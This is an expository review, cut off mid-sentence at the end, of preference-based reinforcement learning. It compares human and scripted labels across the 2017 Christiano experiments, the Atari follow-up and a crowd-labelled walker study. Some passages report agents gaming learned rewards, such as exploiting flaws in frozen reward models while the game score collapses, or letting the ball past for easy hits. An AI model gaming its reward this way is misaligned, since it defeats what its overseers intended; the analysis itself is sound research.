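# Learning policies from small amounts of real human preference data, compared with scripted and synthetic preferences

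## How preference labels train a policy, and who supplies the labels

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action chosen by a rule called the policy. Ordinarily, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every state and action, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward.

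A reward function is easy to write for a game that keeps score. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that it is much harder to write one for robotic manipulation or self-driving. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The programmer has to define success using the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what anyone wanted. A person who could neither write the function nor demonstrate the movement can often still tell which of two attempts came closer to the goal.

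Most research on the method replaces the human labeler with a program that answers the comparisons using an existing reward function. Fairly few studies provide evidence on whether the resulting policies resemble those trained on human answers.

### The learning loop

To train an agent from human preferences, researchers usually fit a reward model to a limited number of human answers. This function then scores every step of the agent's behaviour. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, people cannot supply these rewards directly because they find it hard to give consistent numerical scores, their time is expensive, and an agent needs far more feedback than they could provide.

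To collect preference labels, researchers cut the agent's behaviour into trajectory segments, which are short runs of consecutive states and actions, and usually show them to people as video clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. A query is a pair of segments, and a preference label records whether a person judged the first better, the second better, or the two equal. Many interfaces also let people say that they cannot tell, and researchers discard those queries.

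*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) divides training into a repeating cycle of four steps. First, the policy acts, almost at random early in training, and the software records what happens. The software then picks pairs of segments from this record and sends them to a teacher, human or otherwise, for labelling. Next, the software refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far. Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize the reward model's output, and the updated policy produces new behaviour for the next round of queries.

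The choice of pairs matters when labels are scarce. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels, then asked people to label the pairs where the models' predictions differed most, since those labels should be informative. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### From an answer to a reward

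Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how answers depend on rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

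The training algorithm compares this prediction with the label by means of the cross-entropy loss. For a single query,

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_1 \ln \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - \mu_2 \ln \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1),$$

where $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the teacher chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ for the second and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. The algorithm changes the reward model so as to lower the total loss over all labelled queries.

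Suppose the reward model gives one segment a total of 3 and the other a total of 2. Since $e^3 \approx 20.09$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is $20.09/27.47 = 0.731$. The loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$ if the teacher does prefer the first segment and $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$ if the teacher prefers the second. The unexpected answer also produces a stronger training update, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two totals is 0.731 in size, against 0.269 for the expected answer. A tie gives a loss of 0.813 and moves the totals closer together.

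The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two segments' reward totals. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.731, so the labels leave the zero point of the reward undetermined, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on it. A label also covers a whole segment and doesn't show which moment in it was good, so the model has to infer that from many overlapping comparisons. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) observe in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that each two-way choice carries a single bit of information, which is one reason the method needs so many of them.

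Under the formula, people almost never choose the worse segment when the other is far better. In practice, people sometimes make mistakes even on easy queries, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the answer is random. In the worked example, this lowers the prediction from 0.731 to 0.708, and the prediction can never exceed 0.95, however large the gap between segments. The assumption that people compare summed rewards is disputable, and researchers have proposed other accounts of human choice.

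### The scripted teacher

A scripted teacher, also called an oracle or synthetic labeller, is a program that replaces the person in the second step of the cycle. It needs a task reward, which is the hand-written reward function that comes with a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The learner has no access to this function. The program adds up the task reward over each segment and labels the segment with the higher sum as preferred. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, defines the perfectly rational teacher this way, alongside variants with programmed errors.

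Given two segments with task-reward totals of 3.00 and 2.99, such a teacher chooses the first every time, whereas a teacher following the Bradley-Terry formula would choose it about 50.2% of the time. A person watching the two clips would probably see no difference. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, cite arguments that noise-free answers can make true preferences harder to learn, because uncertainty in the answers carries information about how close two options are.

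A scripted label arrives immediately, costs nothing, and is the same when another laboratory repeats the experiment. Lee and colleagues regard human input as the ideal but call it prohibitive for a benchmark because it would make evaluating new algorithms too slow. Kaufmann and colleagues argue largely for more work with real people, but they still want synthetic feedback at the core of any evaluation because it permits many cheap experiments and fair comparisons between methods.

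The size of a typical study shows why. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested four preference-learning algorithms with and without an addition on nine tasks, using five random seeds each time, for a total of 360 training runs. In the same study's experiment with people, one participant needed 1 to 1.5 hours to label two runs, one for each of two algorithms, on tasks chosen because they needed only 40 or 48 labels. At that pace, labelling all 360 runs would have taken 180 to 270 hours, and most of the nine tasks needed more labels than the tasks in the experiment with people.

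Zhu and colleagues note that most work on human preferences in robotics still uses an oracle reward function because of cost, apart from some qualitative demonstrations such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data* surveyed 45 preference-learning studies published between 2012 and 2024 and found that 22 tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. The survey left out unpublished preprints and work on language models. The count is generous, because a study qualifies even if it used people on one or two tasks and a script for everything else.

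### Fixed data or a moving policy, one person or fifty

How far people could replace a scripted labeller depends partly on when the queries arise. In online preference learning, queries come from the policy as it trains, while in offline preference learning they come from a fixed dataset of behaviour collected beforehand. In the offline case, a reward model is trained on the labels and then used to train the policy.

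Online queries collect labels throughout training, so they cover behaviour that the policy did not show at the start. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their scripted labels at the beginning of training, the agent performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early clips, and the policy was trained to maximize that incomplete reward.

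Online learning is awkward on a small budget, though, because two runs that receive different labels soon behave differently and generate different queries. The answers collected for one run can't simply be reused for the next, and people must be available throughout training. Offline labels can be reused. For example, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took its human labels for simulated walking and hopping from a study published three years earlier. It collected new labels only for its robot-arm tasks, from four people without a robotics background.

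The number of people behind a set of "human labels" varies just as much. Some studies use a single labeller, often a member of the research team. In *LEMUR* (2026), two of the researchers each answered 200 queries about a simulated running robot in under 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a proof of feasibility, not as a measure of how non-experts would do. A small panel is more common. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used five volunteers and 400 queries, delivered in batches of 20 during the first 200,000 training steps. Of the studies in the 45-paper survey, 18 report how many people took part, with a range of 4 to 143 and a median of 19.

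Metcalf and colleagues had a crowd of 50 people answer every query and kept the majority's choice. When the members of a panel instead answer different queries, each label is one person's opinion, and their disagreements become contradictions in the training data. The majority vote removes much of this contradiction but requires 50 judgements per label. It also produces an average person's preferences, which may not fully match those of anyone in the crowd. With a single labeller, it is clear whose wishes the policy should meet.

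### Scoring by the task reward

Lee and colleagues compare trained policies by their return, which is the benchmark's task reward summed over an episode. They divide the average return of a policy trained on preferences by that of a policy trained directly on the task reward. A result of 1.0 means that the two policies have the same average return.

Scoring a policy by the total reward it earns is a sound test when the labels are scripted. Christiano and colleagues give the condition for it: if a reward function generated the teacher's preferences, the agent ought to earn a high total of that reward. A scripted teacher's preferences come from such a function by construction, but a person's may not. Metcalf and colleagues state that they score all their policies with the same function that generates their synthetic labels. Comparing human and synthetic labels in this way therefore judges both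 by the function that produced the synthetic ones.

*LEMUR* had two labellers, one instructed to prefer fast forward running and the other to prefer calm, low-effort motion. The first set of labels produced long, bounding strides, while the second produced a low, crouched gait that covered less ground. Both policies did roughly what their labeller intended. If they had been scored by forward speed alone, the second would have looked like a failure, and it would have been impossible to tell from the score whether its labeller preferred calm motion or wanted speed and repeatedly mislabelled the behaviour.

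When human labels do worse than scripted ones, the gap therefore reflects both labelling errors and differences between people's aims and the script's. The opposite result is easier to interpret, because a mismatch in scoring cannot explain why human labels do better by the script's own measure. Christiano and colleagues found this in the driving game Enduro, where human labels beat scripted ones, apparently because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

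Researchers can use instructions to bring people's aims closer to the task reward, but this changes what the labels measure. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data* told participants beforehand that the better clip of a swinging pole was the one in which it swung higher. *Residual Reward Models* went further and displayed each segment's cumulative reward above its animation, as a "soft reference". The closer such guidance comes to the task reward, the more people reproduce the scripted labels, only more slowly and with some errors. Agreement between human and scripted labels is then weak evidence of what people would prefer without guidance.

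The problem is smaller when the score is cruder. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues report how often the arm completes the task, so a person's preference for opening a drawer gently doesn't lower the score as long as the drawer opens. The results in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* partly fit this explanation. The paper's method averaged 78.6 over seven datasets with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Scores on two walking-robot datasets fell from 108.1 to 90.8 and from 66.3 to 59.4, which accounts for the whole net gap, while scores on the four Meta-World tasks each changed by less than two points. But human labels did better than scripted ones on a hopping robot (109.3 against 105.7), different people labelled the two groups of tasks, and results varied considerably between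 random seeds. The table also gives identical scripted results for two of the Meta-World tasks, which may be a copying error.

The other way to avoid this circularity is to have people judge the trained agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues did this for goals that had no reward function. They described each goal in words and had a person judge how well the trained agent fulfilled it. With this approach, people must spend time on evaluation as well as labelling.

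## The 2017 experiments with 700 and 5,500 human labels

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games, using human labels in some runs and scripted labels in others. They scored the policies by the task reward. This was the first direct comparison of the two kinds of label in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward model. Earlier researchers had also used human comparisons, but on much smaller problems, where they could assume the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

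### Tasks, labellers and instructions

The robots ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator and included a pole hinged to a cart and a four-legged walker called Ant. People answered 700 queries for each robotics task. The researchers repeated the training with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels, and also trained agents directly on the task reward.

On the Atari games, people answered 5,500 queries per game. The paper's text again gives the scripted counts as 350, 700 and 1,400, but this looks like a copying error, because the results that follow include runs with 3,300 scripted labels. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lists the 2017 scores for 3,300 and 5,500 scripted labels.

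Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a short description of what counted as good behaviour. For the one-legged Hopper, the better clip showed the robot's centre moving further to the right, and height broke ties. Before labelling an Atari game, contractors played it for five minutes. They then judged only the events in the clips and ignored details such as how many lives the player had left.

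These instructions roughly described the task reward in words. The researchers also removed the benchmark's penalty for large torques in the robots' joints, because viewers can't see torque in a video. The experiment therefore measured how well people apply a stated criterion to short clips.

### Choosing queries and allowing for mistakes

The software trained three reward models, each on labels drawn at random with replacement, so some labels appeared several times in a model's sample and others not at all. The policy learned to maximize the average of the three models' rescaled outputs.

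To choose queries, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. Suppose the models put the probability that the first segment wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance is 0.107, which is high, so the software will probably show this pair to a person. If all three models predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the software skips the pair, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain prediction possible. The rule therefore favours pairs on which more data might settle a disagreement between the models over pairs that they all predict to be close.

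Later work gives little reason to think that this selection rule saves labels. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random selection on Atari and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it. Matthew Rahtz reproduced the method as a side project and published the code as *learning from human preferences*. He also chose clips at random, because his early experiments suggested that training was more likely to succeed that way. He wonders whether the rule uses too many labels on strange clips and too few on common situations.

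The researchers' other adjustment was the assumption that 10% of answers are random, which lowered the prediction from 0.731 to 0.708 in the earlier example. The loss then uses

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

in place of $\hat P$. This matters most when a labeller makes a mistake on an easy pair. Suppose the reward model puts one segment five points ahead and the labeller chooses the other. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is 5.01 and its slope with respect to the gap is 0.99 in size, close to the maximum of 1, so the label pulls the reward model hard towards the mistaken answer. With the adjustment, the loss is 2.88 and the slope only 0.11. The drawback is that the model also learns little when the labeller is right and its own confident prediction is wrong.

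Half of random answers are correct by chance, so the assumption amounts to a 5% error rate on easy pairs. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates between 5% and 10% in their experiments with people, so the assumed rate was, if anything, slightly too low.

### How many scripted labels a human label was worth

Relative label efficiency is the number of scripted labels needed to reach a given policy performance, divided by the number of human labels needed to reach it. If 700 human labels do as well as 350 scripted ones, the ratio is 0.5.

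Christiano and colleagues report that on the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted labels to equally efficient, except on Ant, where human labels did better. On most Atari games, the 5,500 human labels performed about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels, or about 3,300.

These ratios are rough because the researchers had scripted runs at only a few label counts. The reported ratios match those counts, since 350 is half of 700 and 3,300 is 60% of 5,500. The human results probably lay near one of the scripted curves, which isn't enough to calculate a precise ratio.

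The scores that Ibarz and colleagues list show a further difficulty with Atari. All of these scores come from scripted labels. The 2017 experiments trained the policy with a version of A3C, and the follow-up used DQN, another standard algorithm.

| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
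| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In four of the six games, the 2017 agents reached the same final score with 3,300 scripted labels as with 5,500, though they may have learned at different speeds. If an agent trained on 5,500 human labels also reached that score, we can't tell from the score whether those labels were as useful as 3,300 scripted labels or 5,500 (a ratio of 0.6 or 1). The two scripted budgets led to different final scores only on Qbert and Seaquest, and on Qbert the human-labelled agent never got past the first level.

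The extra labels may have made little difference because the Atari reward models learned from only the latest 3,000. Christiano and colleagues discarded older labels so that new ones, which reflect the policy's current behaviour, would carry enough weight. By the end of training, a run with 5,500 labels had therefore dropped its first 2,500. Chance also affects the scores. With DQN, doubling the number of labels lowered the scores on Beamrider and Qbert.

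### From labels to hours

Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. At that pace, 700 labels take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 labels take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The researchers reported five hours for the longest experiments, which implies about 3.3 seconds per label on Atari.

Later labellers were slower. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, and at that rate 5,500 labels would take 7.3 hours. Rahtz needed about an hour for 500 labels, so 5,500 would have taken about 11 hours.

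These times depend on the length of the clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. They used the shortest clips for which this proportion held. Longer clips made each answer more useful but yielded less information per frame. On the robotics tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames.

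"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Because these costs were already similar, the paper sees diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further, although the comparison covers only one run.

### When people reward progress

Human labels clearly beat scripted ones on Ant and Enduro. The researchers attribute both results to reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal so that the agent can learn before reaching it.

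On Ant, the instructions told contractors to prefer the robot that was standing upright, or failing that, the one whose centre was higher. They were to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The task reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The researchers set this priority, so the result is weak evidence about the contractors' own judgement. A scripted teacher that put posture before speed might have done just as well.

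The Enduro result owes more to the labellers. The player has to overtake other cars, which an untrained agent rarely manages by trying random actions. Contractors were told to favour passing cars and not being passed, but they tended to reward any progress towards passing. The resulting agent outperformed one trained with A3C on the game's own score.

The size of this advantage depended on the training algorithm. Agents trained on scripted labels alone scored 1,400 to 1,600 with DQN but zero with A3C, where almost any useful guidance would have beaten them. In the follow-up, where most agents also started from recorded games by a human expert, Ibarz and colleagues found no advantage for human labels on Enduro.

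Their experiments covered nine Atari games, with 3,400 or 6,800 labels from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Human and scripted labels gave similar results on most games, but human labels did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and the maze-exploration game Montezuma's Revenge. They did better only on Beamrider, probably again because of shaping.

Shaping was part of the problem in all three games. On Pong and Breakout, the labellers prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned this preference, and the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit when play restarted. On Montezuma's Revenge, labellers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying, and the agent became passive. That game was also unusually sensitive to labelling errors. More generally, the labellers favoured clips in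 which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

A preference for progress therefore helps when the intermediate step leads to the goal, but hurts when the agent can repeat that step indefinitely without getting closer. A labeller can't easily tell which is the case from two seconds of play.

Scripted labels can also produce a shaped reward. With 1,400 of them, the simulated robots did slightly better than with the task reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns to reward behaviour that usually precedes high rewards, but they add that small differences in reward scale or training settings could also explain the result. Rahtz noticed something similar in Pong, where his reward model, trained on scripted labels based on points, seemed to give a small reward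 whenever the agent hit the ball.

### Why Qbert went wrong

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the clips, which lasted only 1.7 seconds, were confusing for people to judge. Scripted labels avoid this problem because they are based only on the points scored in each clip.

The follow-up partly supports this explanation. When Ibarz and colleagues compared learned rewards with the game's score over clip-length stretches, the model trained on human labels missed small differences that the model trained on scripted labels captured, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over stretches of 1,000 steps, both models followed the score well, and the agent trained on human labels did about as well as the one trained on scripted labels. However, the human-labelled agent had started from expert demonstrations,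 which may have helped it get past the stage where the 2017 agent got stuck.

### One run per task

Each human result from 2017 comes from a single training run, whereas the scripted results are averages of five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz reports rerunning a successful experiment on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, three times with the same settings. Only one of the three runs succeeded. If runs with the same settings can differ that much, one human-labelled run per task can't reliably distinguish a relative label efficiency of 0.5 from one of 1. The follow-up has the same problem, since its comparison of learned rewards also had only one human-labelled run per game.

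One of the researchers, who knew the method, labelled the Reacher and Cheetah tasks because time was short. Contractors labelled the other six robotics tasks.

Human labels also differed from scripted ones in their timing. The training plan called for many labels early and fewer later. For the robots, a quarter of the labels came from an untrained policy, and the labelling rate then fell by half over the first two million frames. A script can follow this schedule exactly, but contractors worked at uneven rates. When many labels arrive at once, they concern similar behaviour, and other stages of training receive too few. The researchers attribute the irregular progress on Hopper to one contractor's departure from the schedule.

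"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that uneven timing may also explain part of the gap on Atari, along with labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run. The ratio of 0.6 may therefore reflect how the work was organised as well as how well people judged, and better scheduling might have raised it. Researchers have separately studied how many extra labels a given error rate requires, using scripted teachers that make deliberate mistakes.

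Rahtz trained his Pong agent with scripted labels, so his reproduction didn't repeat the comparison between human and scripted labels. He did use human labels to reproduce one behaviour, an Enduro driver that stays level with other cars instead of passing them. Christiano and colleagues had trained this behaviour with about 1,300 of their own labels. They also used their own labels to train a backflip and a Cheetah robot that runs on one leg. None of these behaviours had a reward function, so there was no scripted result to compare with.

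### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues conclude that people should give feedback throughout training, not just at the beginning. Their evidence is the experiment with the endless Pong rallies. That experiment used only scripted labels, with 700 for each robotics task and 5,000 for each Atari game.

The result probably also holds for human labels, because early clips miss later behaviour no matter who answers the queries. But the experiment can't show how much performance would drop with human labels, or whether people's errors would make the drop larger.

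Ibarz and colleagues found a related weakness when they froze reward models that had received labels throughout a successful run and used them to train new agents from scratch. On Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. In the original runs, labellers could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. A finished reward model may therefore need fresh labels before it is used to train another agent.

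## A crowd and a scripted teacher label the same three walker tasks

In the 2017 experiments, each human result came from a single training run, and one contractor's answer decided each label. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple addressed both weaknesses by training ten runs per condition and asking 50 people to answer every query. Their agent, a simulated two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of robotics tasks, had to learn to stand, walk or run. Only the task reward and the instructions to labellers differ between the three tasks.

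### Collecting 280,000 judgements

For each task, the team trained one set of policies on the task reward, one on scripted labels and one on crowd labels. All of them used soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for 500,000 steps. The walker first acted at random for 1,000 steps and then explored for 9,000 more without any task. Ten rounds of queries followed, one every 20,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 190,000. Training continued without new labels for the last 310,000 steps.

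In each round, the software picked 200 queries on which several reward models disagreed. Participants saw the two clips side by side, below a description of success. The walking instructions came from the 2017 experiments, and the team wrote similar ones for standing and running. Participants had the usual four answers, including "equal" and "can't tell", and the majority answer became the label. The team discarded queries where the majority answered "can't tell", at most 27 per round. Each run then used 100 of the remaining labels, chosen at random, so a full run learned from 1,000 labels, the same number as a scripted run.

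The crowd was made up of 2,033 people in 46 countries, who gave about 280,000 judgements in total. Each person gave 138 on average, with a range from 1 to 1,897. Contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds per query. At that speed, the crowd's judgements would take 230 to 390 hours, and one person answering 1,000 queries once each would need 50 to 83 minutes.

This total implies that the ten runs on each task shared one pool of crowd-labelled queries, from which each run drew a different sample. Ten rounds of 200 queries on three tasks make 6,000 queries, or 300,000 judgements at 50 per query. If each run had sent its own queries to the crowd, the total would have been around three million. Differences between the runs therefore reflect the sampling and chance in training, but don't show how the results would vary with another crowd or other clips.

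Sharing a pool also means that most runs learned mainly from clips of other runs' behaviour. A script could label each run's own clips at no cost. If the scripted runs worked that way, they had an advantage unrelated to how well people judge.

### Level until the labels stop

Like Lee and colleagues, Metcalf and colleagues compare each policy with one trained directly on the task reward. Their normalized return averages the ratio over all training steps,

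$$\text{NR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t^{\text{pref}}}{r_t^{\text{task}}},$$

where $r_t^{\text{pref}}$ and $r_t^{\text{task}}$ are the task rewards that the two policies earn at step $t$. Early in training, a score of 1 only means that the policy matches a reference that has itself barely started to learn.

| Task | Crowd, to step 190,000 | Scripted, to step 190,000 | Crowd, after step 190,000 | Scripted, after step 190,000 |
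|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Up to the last round of labels, policies trained on crowd labels scored within 0.02 of those trained on scripted labels. Afterwards, the crowd-label policies reached 88% of the scripted-label policies' score on walk and run, but only 64% on stand.

The spread printed beside each score in the published table matches the variation over training time, not between runs, so it gives no margin of error for the late gap. For scripted labels on stand, the spread is 0.19 before step 190,000, 0.03 after it and 0.21 over the whole of training. A run's overall score is a weighted average of its early and late scores, so if these were spreads between runs, the overall figure could not exceed the larger of the other two, 0.19.

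Metcalf and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of late queries. They argue that once the clips resemble the target behaviour, people are less able than the scripted teacher to guide the policy closer to it. They describe the crowd-labelled policies as dropping in performance, although none of the three average scores fell. The score hardly changed on stand and rose on walk and run, but the scripted scores rose more.

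The timing also allows other explanations. The gap opens when both kinds of teacher stop answering, after which each policy trains against a fixed reward model. The late scores therefore measure how well each final reward model guides training for 310,000 steps without correction. Ibarz and colleagues had already seen new agents exploit fixed reward models trained on human labels. Poor judgements of late clips could have weakened the crowd's model, but so could a mismatch between people's idea of good standing and the task reward. A few more rounds of labels would have helped separate these explanations.

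The task reward can differ considerably from a person's idea of the task. The policy trained on crowd labels to walk scored 0.80 on the reward for walking, but the team notes that it actually runs, since both feet leave the ground. The team adds that the policy trained to run may not lift both feet at once.

The team concludes that the results justify using scripted labellers to develop preference-learning methods and test their components. That work mostly involves comparing methods, but the experiment tested only one. Crowd and scripted labels gave similar scores for that method up to step 190,000, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would rank two methods in the same order. It also used a single label count, so it can't produce a relative label efficiency like the 2017 ratios of 0.5 to 1.

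### The first round, on identical clips

The crowd and the script were given the same queries only in the first round. The policies had received no labels yet, so all conditions could share the same 200 pairs of clips. The crowd judged each pair separately for standing, walking and running. The team removed 27 pairs that people couldn't judge and had the script label the other 173. They then fitted reward models to each kind of label and used those models to train policies for 20,000 steps.

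The crowd labels did better than the scripted teacher's on all three tasks, with scores of 0.66 against 0.54 on stand, 0.87 against 0.69 on walk, and 1.01 against 0.96 on run.

The study's claim that human feedback works better at the start of training is based on this experiment. In the full runs, the crowd was ahead by 0.02 on walk before step 190,000 and slightly behind on the other two tasks. The two results are compatible if the crowd's lead disappeared after a round or two. The 20,000 steps after the first round are about a tenth of the first 190,000, so a lead of 0.18 on walk during those steps would add only 0.02 to the average.

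The result on run is the least informative, because even a policy trained on the task reward takes longer to learn to run than to stand. After 30,000 steps in total, the policies behind a score near 1 probably can't run yet. This also weakens another of the study's conclusions, that policies can perform alike even when the labels often differ, because the main example is run, where label agreement was lowest and the scores were closest.

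Metcalf and colleagues also suggest that people's advantage is larger on easier tasks. The advantage was largest on walk, then stand, then run, but elsewhere they describe stand as the easy task. With only three tasks, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

### What ties do to the labels

On the first-round clips, the crowd's label matched the script's on 71% of queries for stand, 75% for walk and 58% for run. The mismatches include every query the crowd called a tie, because the script never gave a tie on these clips (two totals are almost never exactly equal). If the crowd had called 20% of the run queries ties, for example, it would have agreed with the script on 72.5% of the queries where it chose a clip.

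The team suggests that these ties explain why crowd labels worked better in the first round. At that stage, the walker moves mostly at random and the clips are hard to rank, but the script still labels one as better.

When the reward model gives both clips the same total, a label that prefers one clip makes the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals 0.5 in size, so training pulls them apart. With a tie label the slope is zero, and the totals stay equal. With only 100 labels, a reward model could easily learn to link a tiny difference in reward to some irrelevant detail of the two clips, and labeling such pairs as ties would avoid this.

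This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it. They could have done so by removing the ties from the crowd labels, or by having the script declare a tie whenever two totals were close, and then retraining the policies.

Label agreement fell sharply in the second round on stand and run, and less on walk. On walk it fell again in the last two rounds, which fits the idea that people struggle to label clips from late in training. But agreement rose slightly on stand, where the crowd-labelled policy ended up furthest behind.

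### When people agree with each other

To measure inter-annotator agreement, Metcalf and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed probability that two people give the same answer to a query and $P_e$ is the probability expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Across the three tasks, it rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

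A simple model converts these values into how often one person is right. Suppose that each query has a right answer, people choose only between the two clips, each clip is equally likely to be the better one, and each person is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which gives $\kappa = (2p-1)^2$. A kappa of 0.1 corresponds to people being right 66% of the time, and 0.45 to 84%. These figures are only a guide, because the real participants had four options and the queries varied in difficulty.

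The rise in kappa is hard to reconcile with the explanation for the late gap. One of the study's main findings is that labelling becomes harder as the policy approaches the target, but its analysis of the votes suggests that labelling becomes easier because more pairs contain one clip that is clearly better.

Both could be true if people found it easier to agree with each other but not with the task reward. By the eighth round, the crowd agreed strongly on most stand queries, whereas walk and run had about as many queries with low agreement as with high. Stand was also the task where the crowd matched the script least over training and where the crowd's policy ended up furthest behind. If people had mostly been making random mistakes, they would have disagreed with each other as well. They seem instead to have shared a standard that differs from the task reward, which more votes per query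 wouldn't correct.

The team also tested whether they could improve the policies by keeping only the queries on which people agreed. They gave each query an agreement score from 0, for evenly split votes, to 1, for unanimous ones. For shares of $p$ and $1-p$ between the two clips, a score with that range is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2} - 1}{\sqrt{2} - 1}.$$

An 80–20 split scores 0.40 and a 60–40 split only 0.05. In the first round, most queries scored below 0.4.

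They then trained policies on the 100 first-round queries with the highest scores and on the 100 with the lowest. The table compares the results with those for the random samples and the scripted labels from the first-round experiment.

| Task | Highest agreement | Random sample | Lowest agreement | Scripted labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stand | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
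| Run | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

On stand and walk, selecting for agreement removed the crowd's advantage over the script. The effect of selection may be larger than the table suggests, because only 173 queries were usable and the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 of them.

One possible reason is that the score measures distance from an even split, which also represents a tie. The highest-scoring queries would then include few ties and many obvious comparisons, so the reward model would get little information about close cases. Whatever the cause, buying extra votes to discard disputed queries looks like a poor use of a budget.

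### Fifty votes on one query, or one vote on fifty

If each person is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of 50 people is right about 90% of the time. The same 50 judgements could instead label 50 different queries once each, and about 30 of those labels would be right and 20 wrong.

Learning theory offers a way to compare the two. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) starts from a known bound on the number of labels needed to learn a classifier, a function that sorts examples into two classes. When each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the bound grows in proportion to

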